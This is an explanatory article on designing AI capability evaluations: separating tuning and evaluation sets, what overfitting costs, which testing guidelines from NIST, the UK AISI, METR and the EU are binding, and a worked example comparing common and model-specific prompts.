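The International Network recommends that testers who adapt a prompt divide the test items into three separate sets. They use the exploratory set, typically two to five items, to try things by hand and see how the model behaves. They compare prompts and settings on the tuning set, which usually contains 70% to 80% of the items. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which they do not look at until they have finished tuning. These percentages are a starting point, since a large benchmark can provide enough tuning items with a smaller share.

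Testers may reword unclear instructions, change the layout or adjust how much the model reasons. They should record each change, why they made it and what effect it had, even for settings they later rejected. The Network also advises them to read the model's responses, especially on failed items, and look for misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals.

The separate evaluation set protects against overfitting, which here means choosing a prompt that suits the particular test items and works less well on others. The Network calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and the model's true success rate is 60% with all of them. The standard error of each score is

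$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 prompts would score about 69% on average, and the same prompt would fall back to about 60% on new items. The exaggeration would be smaller in practice because all the prompts share the same items. It would still favour whichever model the tester had tried the most prompts on.

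Setting items aside prevents an inflated score but makes the score less precise. If the evaluation set contains a quarter of a 500-item benchmark, the final score is based on 125 items. At a success rate of 60%, this raises the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 4.4.

A separate evaluation set does not help if the model saw its questions in training. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, therefore withheld the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said models overfit to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

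The way a model is hosted can also lower its score, however good the prompt is. Some companies may offer the same model with a shorter context window or with its numbers stored less precisely, and testers who run it on their own computers may configure it wrongly. The Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. That set has only two to five items, so the comparison would reveal only a drastic fault, and testers would do better to repeat it on the tuning set.

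### Which guidelines are binding

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no broad safety-testing protocol that organisations applied consistently to leading models. The studies differed so much in their benchmarks, numbers of attempts and judges that Ulurmak and Kurban chose not to average the results.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network's July 2026 document still links to this draft, not to a final version.

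The Network based its three principles for designing a protocol on the NIST draft. The principles are comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. The NIST draft also covers agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, and the analysis of results, neither of which the Network's document covers.

A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a method for organisations to design assessments around their own needs, so it favours adapting tests over standardising them. In November, NIST used another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to open a consultation on how to measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

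The UK AI Security Institute uses its elicitation checklist to guide its own research teams, and nobody else is obliged to follow it. The institute also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A model may be harmless when a beginner types simple questions but dangerous when a team can build a scaffold of several cooperating copies. It may therefore be useful to estimate a model's capability separately for each kind of user.

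METR has published an example protocol for testing agents. The International Network refers testers to it for questions its own document does not cover, such as how to design a scaffold or isolate the computer an agent works on. The protocol is a model for others to adapt and has no legal force.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the strictest wording. According to the Network, an appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it comes from what the tester set out to measure and not from a fault in the test, externally valid if it carries over to real conditions, and reproducible if others who repeat the procedure get the same answer.

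Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to its requirements. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet this duty in some other way.

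A flawed test can give the same low score every time, so reproducibility alone would not prevent an underestimate. The external validity requirement is more likely to expose the error, and it gives testers a reason to try more than one procedure.

These documents do not require university researchers to report whether reasoning was on. Journals could require it as a condition of publication, which is why Gringras and Salahshoor address their proposal to editors.

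### A test with a common and a model-specific version

Testers often want both to compare models under equal conditions and to find out what each can do. They can extend the Network's three-way split to serve both aims. The following example uses invented results for two models, A and B, on 500 questions about train journeys like the one at the beginning.

Before testing, the researchers write down that they want to measure the ability to calculate with times. They also fix the scoring rule, the token budget and the amount of tuning. Each model gets 20 versions of the prompt, so that neither benefits from a longer search. They put 5 questions in the exploratory set, 370 in the tuning set and 125 in the evaluation set.

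On the exploratory questions, B gives the wrong answer whenever a passenger changes trains. In its written responses, it adds up the time spent on the trains and leaves out the wait between them. The instructions used the term "travel time", which could include the wait or exclude it. The researchers reword them to specify the time from the first departure to the final arrival, and add a solved example with one change of trains. All the times in the example fall on the hour, so it shows what to count without teaching the model how to subtract 14:35 from 17:10.

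They then use the tuning set to prepare two versions of the test. For the common version, they choose the instructions and examples that give the highest average score across both models. For the model-specific version, they choose the best prompt for each model. They may change the wording, the number of examples, the layout or the amount of reasoning, but they may not change the questions or the standard of correctness, or add a tool that does the calculation.

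Next they check comprehension with questions that need only easy arithmetic but have different answers under the two readings. For instance, one train runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the next from 11:00 to 11:30. The right answer is 90 minutes, but ignoring the wait gives 60. If a model fails, the researchers revise the instructions and test again until it passes. This is also a form of tuning, so they need new check questions for the final version. They run the check in a separate session to keep it out of the prompt for the main test.

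If a model still fails the check with the common version, the researchers can run that version anyway. The score then measures how well the model works with those instructions, and the researchers should not report it as an arithmetic score.

Once the prompts are ready, the researchers freeze the procedure and record the exact model, the settings and the scoring program. Each model then answers the 125 unseen questions twice, once with each version, starting from a fresh prompt every time.

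| | Common version | Model-specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 right (80%) | 103 right (82%) |
| Model B | 80 right (64%) | 105 right (84%) |

A is the better choice for a company that plans to use the common prompt, because it is 16 points ahead. The model-specific scores differ by only two questions, which could easily be chance, so they are not good evidence that either model is better at calculating with times. A tester who ran only the common version might have concluded that B was clearly worse at it.

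Since B answered the same questions twice, the researchers can estimate how certain its improvement is. Let *b* be the number of questions it got right only with its own version, *c* the number it got right only with the common one, and *n* the total. The improvement *D* and its standard error are

$$D=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If *b* is 30 and *c* is 5, the improvement is 20 points with a standard error of 4.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points. This estimates B's elicitation gap only relative to the best prompt the researchers found, and the gap might be larger with a better prompt.

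The model-specific version can also do worse than the common one on unseen questions if the tuning picked a prompt that scored well only by chance. The researchers should report both scores in that case too, because publishing only the higher one for each model would bring back some of the selection that the evaluation set was meant to prevent.

If the researchers change a prompt after seeing the final results, they have used the 125 questions for tuning and need new ones for the final test. A model released a year later can be tested with the frozen common version, which keeps scores comparable over time. But the researchers chose that version to suit models A and B, so it may suit the new model less well. They should therefore also tune a version specifically for the new model, again with 20 attempts.

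Running two versions roughly doubles the cost of the final test, and the tuning adds more. The researchers could spend less by using fewer questions or prompts, but the result would be less certain. The Network does not say what evaluators with little money should prioritise. If the researchers can afford only one version, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. A search for dangerous abilities needs the model-specific version, preferably with several token budgets.
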